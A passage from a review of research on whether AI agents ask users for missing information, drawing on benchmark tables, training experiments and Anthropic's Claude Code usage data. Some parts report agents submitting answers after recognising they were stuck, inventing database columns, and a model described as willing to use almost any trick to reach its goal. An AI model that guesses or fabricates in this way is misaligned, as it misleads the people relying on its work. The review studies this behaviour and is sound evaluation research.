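| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
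| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

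The success rates are pass@3 scores, which count a task as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds. Even so, GPT-5.4 solved only two of the 150 software tasks when it had to ask. A user who runs the agent once will usually get worse results than the table suggests. Each solved task had between one and three successful runs, so Claude's single-run success rate was between 13% and 39% on database tasks and between 3% and 9% on software tasks.

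The paper's figures don't quite agree, though all of them show a very large drop when the models had to ask. The text gives a range of 64% to 88% for software tasks with full information, and best scores of 38% on database tasks and 12% on software tasks when the models had to ask. The opening chart shows 75% to 89% with full information and 4% to 24% with `ask_human`. The chart seems to average the two kinds of task. Averaging the table the same way gives 77% to 87% and 4% to 24%, so the remaining differences are small and may come from an earlier round of tests.

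The drop is so steep partly because an agent needs the answer to every blocker in a task. Claude asked about 61% of the blockers on database tasks, which have four on average. If it had found each one independently, it would have found all four in about 14% of runs, and in at least one of three runs on 36% of tasks. It solved 39.3% of tasks. This rough match suggests that missed blockers explain most of its failures. It also means that success rates fall much faster than recall does. Even an agent that found 90% of blockers would find all four in only 66% of runs.

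GPT-5.3 Codex asked an average of one question per database task, so it usually had no chance of solving the task. Claude averaged 4.5 questions and Gemini 6.6. On software tasks, Claude asked the most questions, but only about a quarter of them addressed a real gap. This gave it the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models, yet it solved the most software tasks.

All four models solved far fewer software tasks than database tasks when they had to ask. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much about ordinary engineering practice that they fill a gap in the code with whatever is usual, while an undefined business term is easier to recognise as a gap. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

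### How each family of models failed

Trinh and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify more than 3,600 failed runs. OpenAI's models mostly failed by acting on false beliefs. When asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another run, the model used a column called `economic_resilience` to represent "stable economic conditions", although according to the notes that column did not exist in the production database. Without `ask_human`, false beliefs accounted for 76% to 88% of the OpenAI models' reasoning failures on database tasks. Adding the tool hardly changed the pattern, because a model won't ask about a gap it hasn't detected.

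Gemini asked more often but too broadly. Without `ask_human`, it also tended to stall, exploring the database without running the decisive query. Trinh and colleagues report that the tool got Gemini to act but that its actions were mostly wrong, since wrong tool calls rose from 38% to 82% of its tool-use failures. The underlying counts are more encouraging, because wrong calls fell from 19 to 14 and stalls fell from 28 to 3.

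In nine of its 20 "alignment" failures (45%), where an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up, Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues conclude that Claude can detect uncertainty but does not act on it. But all nine runs come from the condition without `ask_human`, when Claude had nobody to ask. With the tool available, the figure was eight out of 20, not far above GPT-5.3 Codex's 12 out of 34. When the researchers read the runs themselves, they found that Claude was the only model to state outright that a task was impossible. That is some evidence of a difference between the model families, but I would not conclude much from nine runs.

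### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3 32B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones, to get better at asking questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the run, it also earned a reward equal to the share of blockers it had asked about.

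Under these rules, the agent that asks 50 questions to find four of the five blockers scores −2.6 (4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 0.8). An agent that finds the same four with five questions scores 1.9, and one that never asks scores zero. Asking when in doubt is still the better strategy. In a task with four blockers, a question on target adds 0.55, including its share of the final reward, and a wasted one subtracts 0.1. A question therefore raises the total reward on average if it has more than about a 15% chance of being on target.

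The researchers trained one copy of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested them on 30 other tasks of each kind. In Scale's own edition of *HIL-BENCH*, Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% on database tasks and from 4% to 21% on software tasks. Pass@3 rose from 11% to 24% on database tasks and from 1% to 7% on software tasks. The six-point Pass@3 gain on software tasks amounts to only about two of the 30 test tasks, so the improvement in Ask-F1 is the stronger result.

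The training also carried over from one kind of task to the other. The copy trained only on software tasks reached an Ask-F1 of 30% on database tasks, and the copy trained only on database tasks reached 12% on software tasks. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve alone.

A simpler lesson, that using `ask_human` helps, would also carry over between domains. Every training task had at least three blockers, so a model could gain by asking more everywhere. The same Llama model also judged the questions in both domains, so the trained model may have learned the phrasing that Llama accepts. Running the trained model on tasks with no missing information would help to settle this, because a model that had only learned to ask more would ask needless questions on them. Either way, the experiment shows that a modest amount of training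 can make an agent ask more of the questions it needs to.

### Is judgment missing, or capability?

*HiL-Bench* (2026), the same team's summary for Scale's website, calls the failure to seek help "a training problem, not a capability problem". The team argues that the models can solve the tasks when given the information and have a tool for getting it, so they must lack the judgment to use the tool.

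Missing information must cause most of the drop in pass rates, because Scale kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model did well with full information. But this filter also removed every task in which a sensible guess would have worked, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much failing to ask hurts performance in everyday work.

Some of the failures are due to the strictness of the model that answers the agents' questions. In a check against human labels, it accepted 91% of valid questions. At that rate, an agent that asked one valid question about each of four blockers, and never rephrased, would get all four answers only 69% of the time. The answering model also rejects broad questions, where a colleague might ask which part the agent meant, and it answers only one part of a question that covers two blockers. An agent told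 that its question is irrelevant might conclude that the detail doesn't matter. This strictness probably hurt Gemini, which asked many broad questions, more than GPT-5.3 Codex, which asked so few questions that a more lenient answering model would hardly have helped.

The harder problem is that noticing a gap seems to be a capability itself. To ask what counts as a "quick" pit stop, an agent has to search for a definition, realise that none exists, and recognise that a guess isn't good enough. Harding and Sharadin hold that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The system prompt had already told these agents to ask about anything they couldn't resolve, so an agent that overlooked a gap was not obviously unwilling to ask. The training succeeded, but that doesn't show whether the agents already had the capability, because training can create abilities as well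 as bring out existing ones.

In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested commercial coding tools on HiL-Bench tasks, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7. With their default instructions and built-in question tools, Codex had a pass@3 of 7% and Claude Code had 3%. The researchers then added the `ask_human` tool, guidance on when and how to ask, and in some versions a warning that the agent would fail if it did not ask.

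Codex's pass@3 rose to 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. It could evidently find many of the gaps, so much of its earlier silence came from a low propensity to ask or from default instructions that discouraged questions. Claude Code reached only 15%. The warning that worked for Codex led Claude Code to ask just 0.9 more questions on average, and it responded better to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code. Claude Code may have been worse at finding the gaps, or it may have kept trusting its own inferences despite the instructions. The term "judgment" covers both possibilities, but they call for different remedies.

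### Later models

The original paper found that no leading model recovered more than a fraction of its full-information performance, but this is no longer true. On December 5, 2026, Scale Labs listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3%, Grok 4.7 at 76.0%, GPT-6 Astra at 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.0%.

The leaderboard does not label these scores, but they are almost certainly pass@3. About four in five of them correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300, which is expected of a success rate but generally not of Ask-F1. GPT-5.4's 9.7% is also close to its average pass@3 of 9.3% in the paper. Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38.3%, up from 24% in the leaderboard's older text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has risen from about 20% to 35.3%. Scale AI does not explain either change, so some of the apparent progress since April may come from changes in how it ran the tests.

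Even so, a rise from 38% to nearly 80% is large. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them, but better asking is the most natural explanation for much of the gain. Developers now also advertise the behaviour. Meta's product page *Muse Spark 1.3* says that the model, which scored 66.9%, "asks for input when needed".

A user still can't infer from these scores that an agent will ask every time. If Muse Wonder solves 80% of tasks at least once in three runs, its success rate on a single run could be between 27% and 80%, and the leaderboard doesn't report pass^3, which would narrow the range. Asking also seems to lag behind coding. In October, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, which tests long software tasks, but it scores 57.0% on HiL-Bench. The benchmarks use different tasks and software around the model, so the 42-point gap is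 only a rough guide, but little of it can come from an inability to write code.

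## Search and planning agents: whether they ask, and whether the question matters

An agent can fail to get information it needs from a person because it doesn't ask, asks about something that makes no difference, or asks a good question and gets a reply that leaves out the answer. A failed coding task seldom shows which of these failures happened, but tests of search and planning agents make them easier to tell apart.

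### Questions with two plausible answers

*InteractComp* tests search agents on 210 questions that each fit more than one answer. To write a question, an annotator picks an obscure correct answer and a popular look-alike, such as Hornussen, a Swiss team sport, and baseball. The question describes only what the two share. For example, players take turns hitting a projectile that can fly at over 100 mph, and the other side tries to intercept it in the air. A simulated user has the details that set Hornussen apart, such as the plastic puck and the wooden boards that defenders use to block it. The agent can ask about these details, but only in yes-or-no questions.

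The annotators also checked that searching alone would not answer the questions. They looked through the first five pages of Google results for each question, and three models tried to answer it without asking the user anything. If two or more models succeeded, the annotators revised the question.

When the agents were free to search, ask or answer, the 17 models got between 6.5% and 13.7% of the tasks right. GPT-5 did best and asked the user between one and two questions per task on average. GLM-4.5 asked only about four questions across all 210 tasks. The prompt allowed the agents to ask and included the warning "Your initial understanding is likely incomplete."

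Eight of the models also attempted the questions under other conditions. The table shows the share of questions they answered correctly.

| Model | Search only | Search, with questions optional | Questions but no search | Missing details supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.5% | 13.7% | 25.2% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.3% | 11.7% | 15.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 10.3% | 12.4% | 70.0% |
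| o3 | 8.8% | 10.0% | 12.9% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 7.8% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 40.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.3% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 59.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 6.7% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 6.7% | 53.4% |

All eight models did far better when given the missing details, so most of their failures came from a lack of information. Surprisingly, six of them gained between two and twelve percentage points when they could ask questions but not search. This may be because an agent has to ask or guess unless it can spend its turns searching. If so, a better search tool could make an agent less likely to ask.

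Like HiL-Bench, this test is designed to rule out sensible guesses, which lowers the scores. In everyday use, someone who describes a sport where players take turns hitting a fast projectile usually means baseball. The test also can't detect needless questions.

### What happens when the agent has to ask

To find out whether the models could do better by asking more, the researchers required agents to ask a minimum number of questions, from two to ten, before answering. They tried this with four models on 50 of the tasks.

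| Model | Free to choose: questions asked | Free to choose: correct | Forced: questions asked | Forced: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.9 | 20% | 9.4 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.5 | 10% | 12.6 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.8 | 8% | 10.5 | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 | 8% | 11.2 | 6% |

The forced figures somewhat overstate the effect of forcing, because each is a model's best result across five minimums and a single task changes the score by two percentage points.

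*InteractComp* attributes the failures to overconfidence and concludes that the models have an ability they do not use. This fits GPT-5 well. Its accuracy doubled when it had to ask questions, so it could evidently ask useful ones and use the answers. Much of its earlier failure therefore came from its tendency not to ask. In 70.5% of its failed runs in the main test, it answered after asking little or nothing.

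GPT-4o-mini is the opposite case, a model that readily asks questions but lacks the ability to choose good ones. In the main test it spent 74% of its turns asking, more than any other model, yet got only 7.1% of the tasks right. Forcing it to ask even more did not help.

Claude Sonnet 4 rarely asked questions when free to choose, and when forced to ask more than ten, it still got only 18% right. In most of its failures in the main test, it had investigated but settled on the wrong candidate. In a failed attempt at the Hornussen question, an agent asked four questions and ran three searches, all about features of hockey such as sticks and ice. It then answered "Ice Hockey" with 75% confidence.

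Even GPT-5 fell well short of the 67.9% it reached on the full set when given the missing details. The yes-or-no format explains only part of the gap. When the simulated user could answer in full sentences, GPT-5 got 25.7% of all 210 tasks right, up from 13.7%. An agent that is forced to ask questions still has to think of the right ones.

### Searching when only the user knows the answer

The models tested in *InteractComp* date from 2024 and 2025. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions that each require a chain of searches with one to three ambiguous steps. One question refers to a game by the studio Pathea Games that "won an award", which fits both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. The next step asks about the publisher of the game's predecessor, so a wrong guess could lead the rest of the search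 to the wrong company.

The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. When Tao and colleagues removed the ambiguity, the five models they retested gained 27 to 40 percentage points.

They also compared what agents did at 146 ambiguous steps that nine of the models all reached. Agents that searched and then asked the user got past the step 93.4% of the time. Agents that guessed after at most three searches succeeded 56.5% of the time, and those that guessed after more than three, 51.9%. Tao and colleagues suggest that agents in the last group had often noticed several candidates but kept searching for a way to choose between them, when only the user knew which was right.

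Agents are likely to search more when a step is hard, so the extra searches probably did not cause the lower success rate. The gap is also small, and one of the nine models showed the reverse. The much larger advantage of asking is more convincing, although agents may have asked at steps where it was easier to see what to ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked most often, but at only about 60% of these steps.

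Those questions were prompted, because Tao and colleagues' main prompt included an instruction to ask for clarification if the search results were "insufficient to uniquely identify the answer". They call the prompt neutral because it doesn't mention ambiguity. A second prompt, with a warning that questions might fit several candidates, raised average accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%. Asking often is also different from asking well. Under the main prompt, Qwen3.6-Max asked roughly one question per 14 tasks, but 95% of its questions were on target.

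### When the agent can find out for itself

An agent wastes the user's time when it asks for information that is already in the records. Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, give the example of a customer who wants to change the boots in an order to size 8 in the same material. The customer gives a name and ZIP code but doesn't remember the email address on the account. One agent asks for the email address and order number sixteen times and never changes the boots. A better agent uses the name and ZIP code to look up the account, finds the order there, then looks for size 8 boots in the same material.

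Levy and colleagues use this case to distinguish two kinds of proactivity. Horizontal proactivity means looking for information that nobody mentioned but that the agent can already tell it needs, such as the customer's account. Vertical proactivity means looking for information that the agent learns it needs only after finding something else. For instance, the agent can't look for boots in the same material until it has found the order and seen the material.

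They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to do both better. At a given point in a task, they sampled eight possible next questions and let the run continue from each. They trained the model to prefer questions that led to the needed evidence sooner. Most of these questions were search queries or record lookups rather than questions to a person.

On a set of problems that require several searches in a row, the trained model found 89.5% of the needed evidence, while the untrained model found 78.3% after asking the same number of questions. The trained model's final answers were not detectably better. In a separate check, two people agreed 88% of the time on whether a question asked about something the request had not mentioned. They agreed only 68% of the time on which of two questions was better, so even people find it hard to judge a question before seeing what it leads to.

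The trained model also got better at serving simulated customers of an online shop, which it had not been trained to do. In a small sample of 25 tasks, it completed about a third, compared with about an eighth before training, and asked fewer questions. A model 15 times larger completed fewer than a fifth and needed more follow-up messages from the customer.

This is only indirect evidence about unprompted questions. The trained model's sole job was to ask the next question or stop, so it did not have to decide to start asking. But neither the customer nor the developer told it which facts to look for, so it had to work those out from the request and the records.

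### Which missing facts change the plan

Some facts that only the user knows are still not worth asking about. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, 43 planning tasks that measure how much each missing fact matters. In each task, an agent makes a plan, such as a nurse roster or a set of delivery routes. The operator who requested the plan knows several facts that the records omit or get wrong.

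One task is to plan shared rides with two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but the operator knows that today it must be back by 10:00. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. Both facts sound important, but only the first affects the best plan. Tang and colleagues call the second a twin, meaning a fact that resembles an important one but leaves the best plan unchanged.

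They identify twins with a solver, a program that finds the best plan under a given set of constraints. First, they define the loss of a plan. A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. For any other plan, when the aim is to minimise cost,

loss = (cost of the plan − cost of the best plan) / cost of the best plan

with a maximum of 1. An agent that hasn't asked about a fact doesn't know whether the fact holds, but has to choose a plan anyway. The value of asking is the loss that remains in the worse case, even if the agent chooses the safest plan:

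regret = min over plans [ max( loss if the fact does not hold, loss if it holds ) ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest route is 100 km if a bridge is open and 120 km if it is closed. The 100 km route has a loss of 1 if the bridge is closed. The 120 km route works either way and has a loss of 0.2 if the bridge is open, so it is the safest plan and the regret is 0.2. If the shortest route did not use the bridge, the regret would be zero and there would be no reason to ask.

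A fact can substantially lower the possible profit and still have zero regret if it doesn't change the best decision. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend is the same at either price, so the agent would gain nothing by asking.

The value of a question can also depend on what else the agent knows. In the ride-sharing task, the regret for vehicle 1's deadline is 0.353 for an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 for an agent that knows all the other facts. For a 25-minute limit on rides, the regret is zero for the first agent and 0.141 for the second. A developer therefore can't rely on a fixed list of the most important questions.

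### How well planning agents choose their questions

Tang and colleagues tested four recent models. They told the agents that their first plan would be carried out and scored, so the agents had a strong reason to ask questions before planning. The operator answered only specific questions, because otherwise an agent could ask "any other constraints?" and learn everything at once.

| Model | Questions per task | Facts that mattered: share uncovered | Twins: share uncovered | First plans that could not be carried out |
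|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans could not be carried out. GLM-5.3 Flash failed mainly because it asked hardly any questions. The other three models asked regularly, but they were only slightly more likely to uncover a fact that mattered than a twin. This preference disappeared on the 17 large tasks where the solver could prove which plan was best. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and uncovered 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

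The comparison with twins is a little unfair to the agents, because the solver has the answers and an agent deciding what to ask does not. If vehicle 2 had to be back by 9:30 instead of 10:40, the plan might have changed, so asking about the deadline could well have been sensible. A fairer measure would average over the answers the operator might plausibly give. But this objection doesn't excuse the agents for missing facts that mattered, and even GPT-6.1 Sol failed to uncover nearly half of those.

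Agents that operate a computer for a user also choose their questions poorly. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users with different personalities often left requirements unsaid when they wanted information. GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of these cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and every other model in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions the models asked across the benchmark, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

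### Replies that leave out the answer

A good question helps only if the person answers it. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, and compared their replies with those of a language model that was given the facts and the rules for answering. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. The language model left out that fact in 7% of its replies.

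Suppose an agent plans a route that ends at 11:00 without asking when vehicle 1 has to be back. A person might reply, "No, that won't work today," and the agent would then have to find out why. A simulated operator is more likely to reply, "No, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00." The agent can now fix the route, and a test that scores only the final plan will count the task as a success, even though the agent never asked about the deadline.

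In the main test, the simulated operator was adjusted to withhold facts about as often as people do, but agents still recovered from many wrong plans. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, yet the share of its plans that could not be carried out fell from 98% to 58% after at most two revisions. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend judging an agent's questions by its first plan, before it receives any feedback.

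Their own comparison shows only a small effect on final scores. On 22 tasks, the same planning agent produced final plans that could not be carried out 6.1% of the time with the unadjusted simulated operator and 7.6% of the time with people, a difference that could easily be chance. The first plans differed more, and in the other direction. With the simulated operator, 48.5% could not be carried out, compared with 32.9% with people, possibly because people gave slightly more facts per reply.

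A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found more inflation in success rates. It compared 451 people playing the customers in τ-bench with 31 simulated users. The same agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most general-purpose models, when playing the customer, produced higher success rates than people did.

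Part of the reason is that simulated customers volunteer more information. A real customer might open with "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulated one often gives a full name, email address, order number and date. The agent then has less to ask about, so it can score well on a test even if it would fail with a customer who says little. The simulated customers were also more polite and less likely to blame the agent. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt to make one of them more lifelike, some of its habits became more like people's, but it resembled them less overall.

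The people in both studies were playing a role, and real customers may behave differently when their own money is at stake. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shop tasks. Simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. The agents' success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user.

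A simulated user can also mislead an agent that asks. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. Some of that gap may reflect harder tasks, but an agent can ask a sensible question and still fail because it followed a false answer.

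## Claude Code in use, and workflows that depend on the agent asking

Records of people using coding agents at work show how often an agent stops to ask in practice, when the result matters more to the user than it would to someone playing the user in an experiment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 to early 2026.

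The study measures work in turns, which start when Claude Code begins work and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. To compare questions with interruptions, Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 sessions by how complex the user's goal was. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading users' sessions, so they checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could.

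Anthropic reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more often as tasks got harder, but its questions increased faster. On harder tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Anthropic then had Claude sort the reasons for stopping, using a separate sample of 500,000 completed turns. The five most common were:

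| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the 13% are plainly questions about an unclear request. Asking the user to choose between approaches may also be a clarifying question if the right approach depends on something only the user knows, but sometimes the agent could have made the choice itself. The 11% are requests for permission.

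Some of the questions may also have been prompted. Anthropic notes that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude Code proposes a plan before it edits anything, might affect how often it asks. The company trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but questions that come from training alone still count as unprompted.

### The turns nobody counted

Anthropic's data don't show how reliably Claude Code asks when it needs to, because nobody counted the turns in which it needed to ask and didn't. As a made-up example, suppose it asks a question in 15% of turns on hard tasks. It would be perfectly reliable if those were exactly the turns that lacked something essential. But if 60% of turns lacked something essential, it would have failed to ask in at least three-quarters of them.

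Claude asks more questions as tasks get more complex. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The increase doesn't show that Claude asks reliably, because harder tasks probably contain more gaps. If 10% of easy turns and 30% of hard ones lack necessary information, and the agent asks about half of the gaps in each, its questions will triple from 5% to 15% of turns while it still misses half of the gaps.

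Interruptions partly show how often Claude Code fails to ask when it should. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. In 32% of interruptions, or roughly 2% to 3% of turns, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. Claude Code should probably have asked first in some of these cases, but in others the user may have added something it had no reason to look for. The count also excludes the worst failures, in which the user never notices a wrong guess and so doesn't interrupt.

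### A habit that changes between versions

Anthropic has released several new models since the study, and its developer guides describe different stopping behaviour in each. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* notes that in "rare cases", deep into a long session, the model might announce its next step without taking it, or ask for permission when it already has enough to proceed. After two days with the model in June, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described it in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* as ready to use almost any trick it knew to reach its goal.

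Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, the guide to the next version, says developers may see the model end turns too soon or ask permission to do work the user has already requested. As a remedy, it provides a block of text for the system prompt, which begins by telling the model that it is operating autonomously and that the user is not watching and can't answer questions. The guide's Korean edition, *Claude Fable 5.1 프롬프팅*, attributes much of the effect to this opening. It also warns that the block may make the model ask less often about ambiguous requests, and advises developers to check for this in their own work.

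Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, sometimes ends its turn with a list of remaining work or an offer to continue, or stops at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* reports that this happens more often when the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks, is low or medium. The guide also has a section for developers whose agents ask for unnecessary approvals or hold off on routine work.

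None of these guides gives a rate, so they don't show whether Fable 5.2 asks more clarifying questions than Fable 5 did. Requests for permission are a poor substitute for clarifying questions, because an agent can ask "Shall I apply this?" at every step and still guess which of two configuration files the user meant. The guides do show that developers need to revisit a workflow when they change models. For example, a team might tell Fable 5.1 that nobody is watching so that it stops asking permission, then reuse that prompt with a later model and lose questions the team needed. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to treat a technique that names a model as measured on that model, and to retest it before using it with another.

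### What a given rate of asking buys

Suppose a task has four gaps and the agent raises each one with probability 0.6, independently of the others. It will raise all four in 13% of runs (0.6⁴), or in 81% if the probability per gap is 0.95 (0.95⁴). This is the same calculation as pass^k, with gaps in place of repeated attempts. Independence is the pessimistic assumption here, because if the agent tends to catch all of the gaps in some runs and none in others, the 13% could be as high as 60%.

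Needless questions need a separate calculation, because they come from the tasks with nothing missing. Take 1,000 tasks, of which 200 have a gap, and an agent that asks in 60% of those and in 10% of the rest:

| | Agent asks | Agent stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks with a gap | 120 | 80 misses |
| 800 complete tasks | 80 needless questions | 720 |

Users will notice that two-fifths of the agent's questions are needless. They are less likely to notice that a request can have a gap even when the agent asks nothing. The agent asks nothing on 800 tasks, and 80 of those have a gap. The chance of a gap is 20% before the agent starts and 10% after it stays silent, so a manager who takes silence as a sign that the request was complete will be wrong one time in ten.

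Encouraging the agent to ask more usually raises both rates. Suppose a new prompt raises the first from 60% to 80% and the second from 10% to 30%. Misses fall from 80 to 40, and the total number of questions doubles from 200 to 400. The agent asks five extra questions for each miss avoided, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a miss is compared with an extra question.

### When a question is worth its cost

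An agent that has found a gap can weigh a guess against a question by the same rule as a chat assistant. If q is the chance that its guess is wrong, W the cost of a wrong guess and A the cost of asking, it should ask when

q > A / W

Questions and wrong guesses can both take up much more of a person's time when the model is an agent. If a question takes three minutes to answer and a wrong guess takes two hours to fix, the agent should ask whenever its guess has more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong. If only half of its questions get a usable answer, asking saves half as much time on average, so the threshold doubles to 5%.

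Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) identify three drawbacks of asking in *LHAW*. A question interrupts someone who is doing something else, it holds up the work until the answer comes, and too many questions make people trust the agent less. The delay can outweigh the other two, because an agent that stops to ask at eleven at night may wait until morning for an answer it might have had in seconds if it had asked when the user handed over the task.

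Anthropic's suggested prompts for Fable 5.1 partly solve this problem. They instruct the model to first do everything that doesn't depend on the answer, then state its assumption. If a wrong guess would be dangerous or would waste the work, the model should instead deliver what it has finished and end with the question. The user still loses some time, but the agent will have done some of the work overnight.

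### Gaps that do no harm

The rule also needs a value for q, which is sometimes close to zero because the agent will get the missing detail right without help. Pu and colleagues at Scale AI looked for such cases. They took complete tasks from the benchmarks MCP-Atlas (software tool use), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro. They used a language model to pick out the details in each request, deleted one or two, and ran agents several times on what was left.

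Pu and colleagues call the gap outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded and the results varied, and benign if every run succeeded. They also discarded requests that had turned into a different but complete task. For example, a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a clear request for all users once the age range is removed.

For TheAgentCompany, this left 215 shortened requests, of which 146 (68%) were outcome-critical, 54 (25%) divergent and 15 (7%) benign. Harmless gaps are probably more common in ordinary requests, because the method favoured details that a language model had rated as important and hard to guess. Some gaps may also have been labelled critical only because the task was difficult. Even with complete instructions, the models succeeded at least once in three attempts on only 54% to 69% of TheAgentCompany tasks.

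Whether missing information does harm also depends on the agent and the material it can consult. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the shortened tasks at least once in three attempts when it had nobody to ask. When it could ask, it did so in 11% of runs and still solved 79%. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 69% to 91%. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of runs, and its success rate rose by 32 percentage points. Because Sonnet 4.5 asked almost seven times as often on MCP-Atlas as on SWE-Bench Pro, builders can't assume that a rate of asking measured on someone else's benchmark will hold for their own work.

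Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent would adjust to how much a question would inconvenience the user. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the MCP-Atlas tasks with different descriptions of the user. One described someone sitting with the agent and waiting to answer. Another described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in average score |
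|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
| None added | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things, but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The score is the average share of each task that the agent got right, and the gain is the improvement over runs where it had nobody to ask. Going from the executive prompt to the plain prompt added 62 questions and 6.6 points. The next 80 questions added only 2.3 points. We would expect this if the agent drops the least important questions first, and the averages by type of gap are consistent with that. Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.99 questions per run about outcome-critical gaps when the user was waiting, and 0.22 about benign gaps when the user was busy. The results come from one model, and small differences between rows may be chance, but they suggest that telling an agent how valuable its user's time is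 has some effect in the right direction.

### Answers that arrive too late

A question asked halfway through a task may burden the user as much as one asked at the start but help much less. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured the difference using 84 of the shortened tasks from LHAW. The researchers removed the agents' tool for asking questions and inserted the missing detail as a message from the user after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of steps the complete task normally took.

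Their starting point was a simple model of what late answers are worth:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

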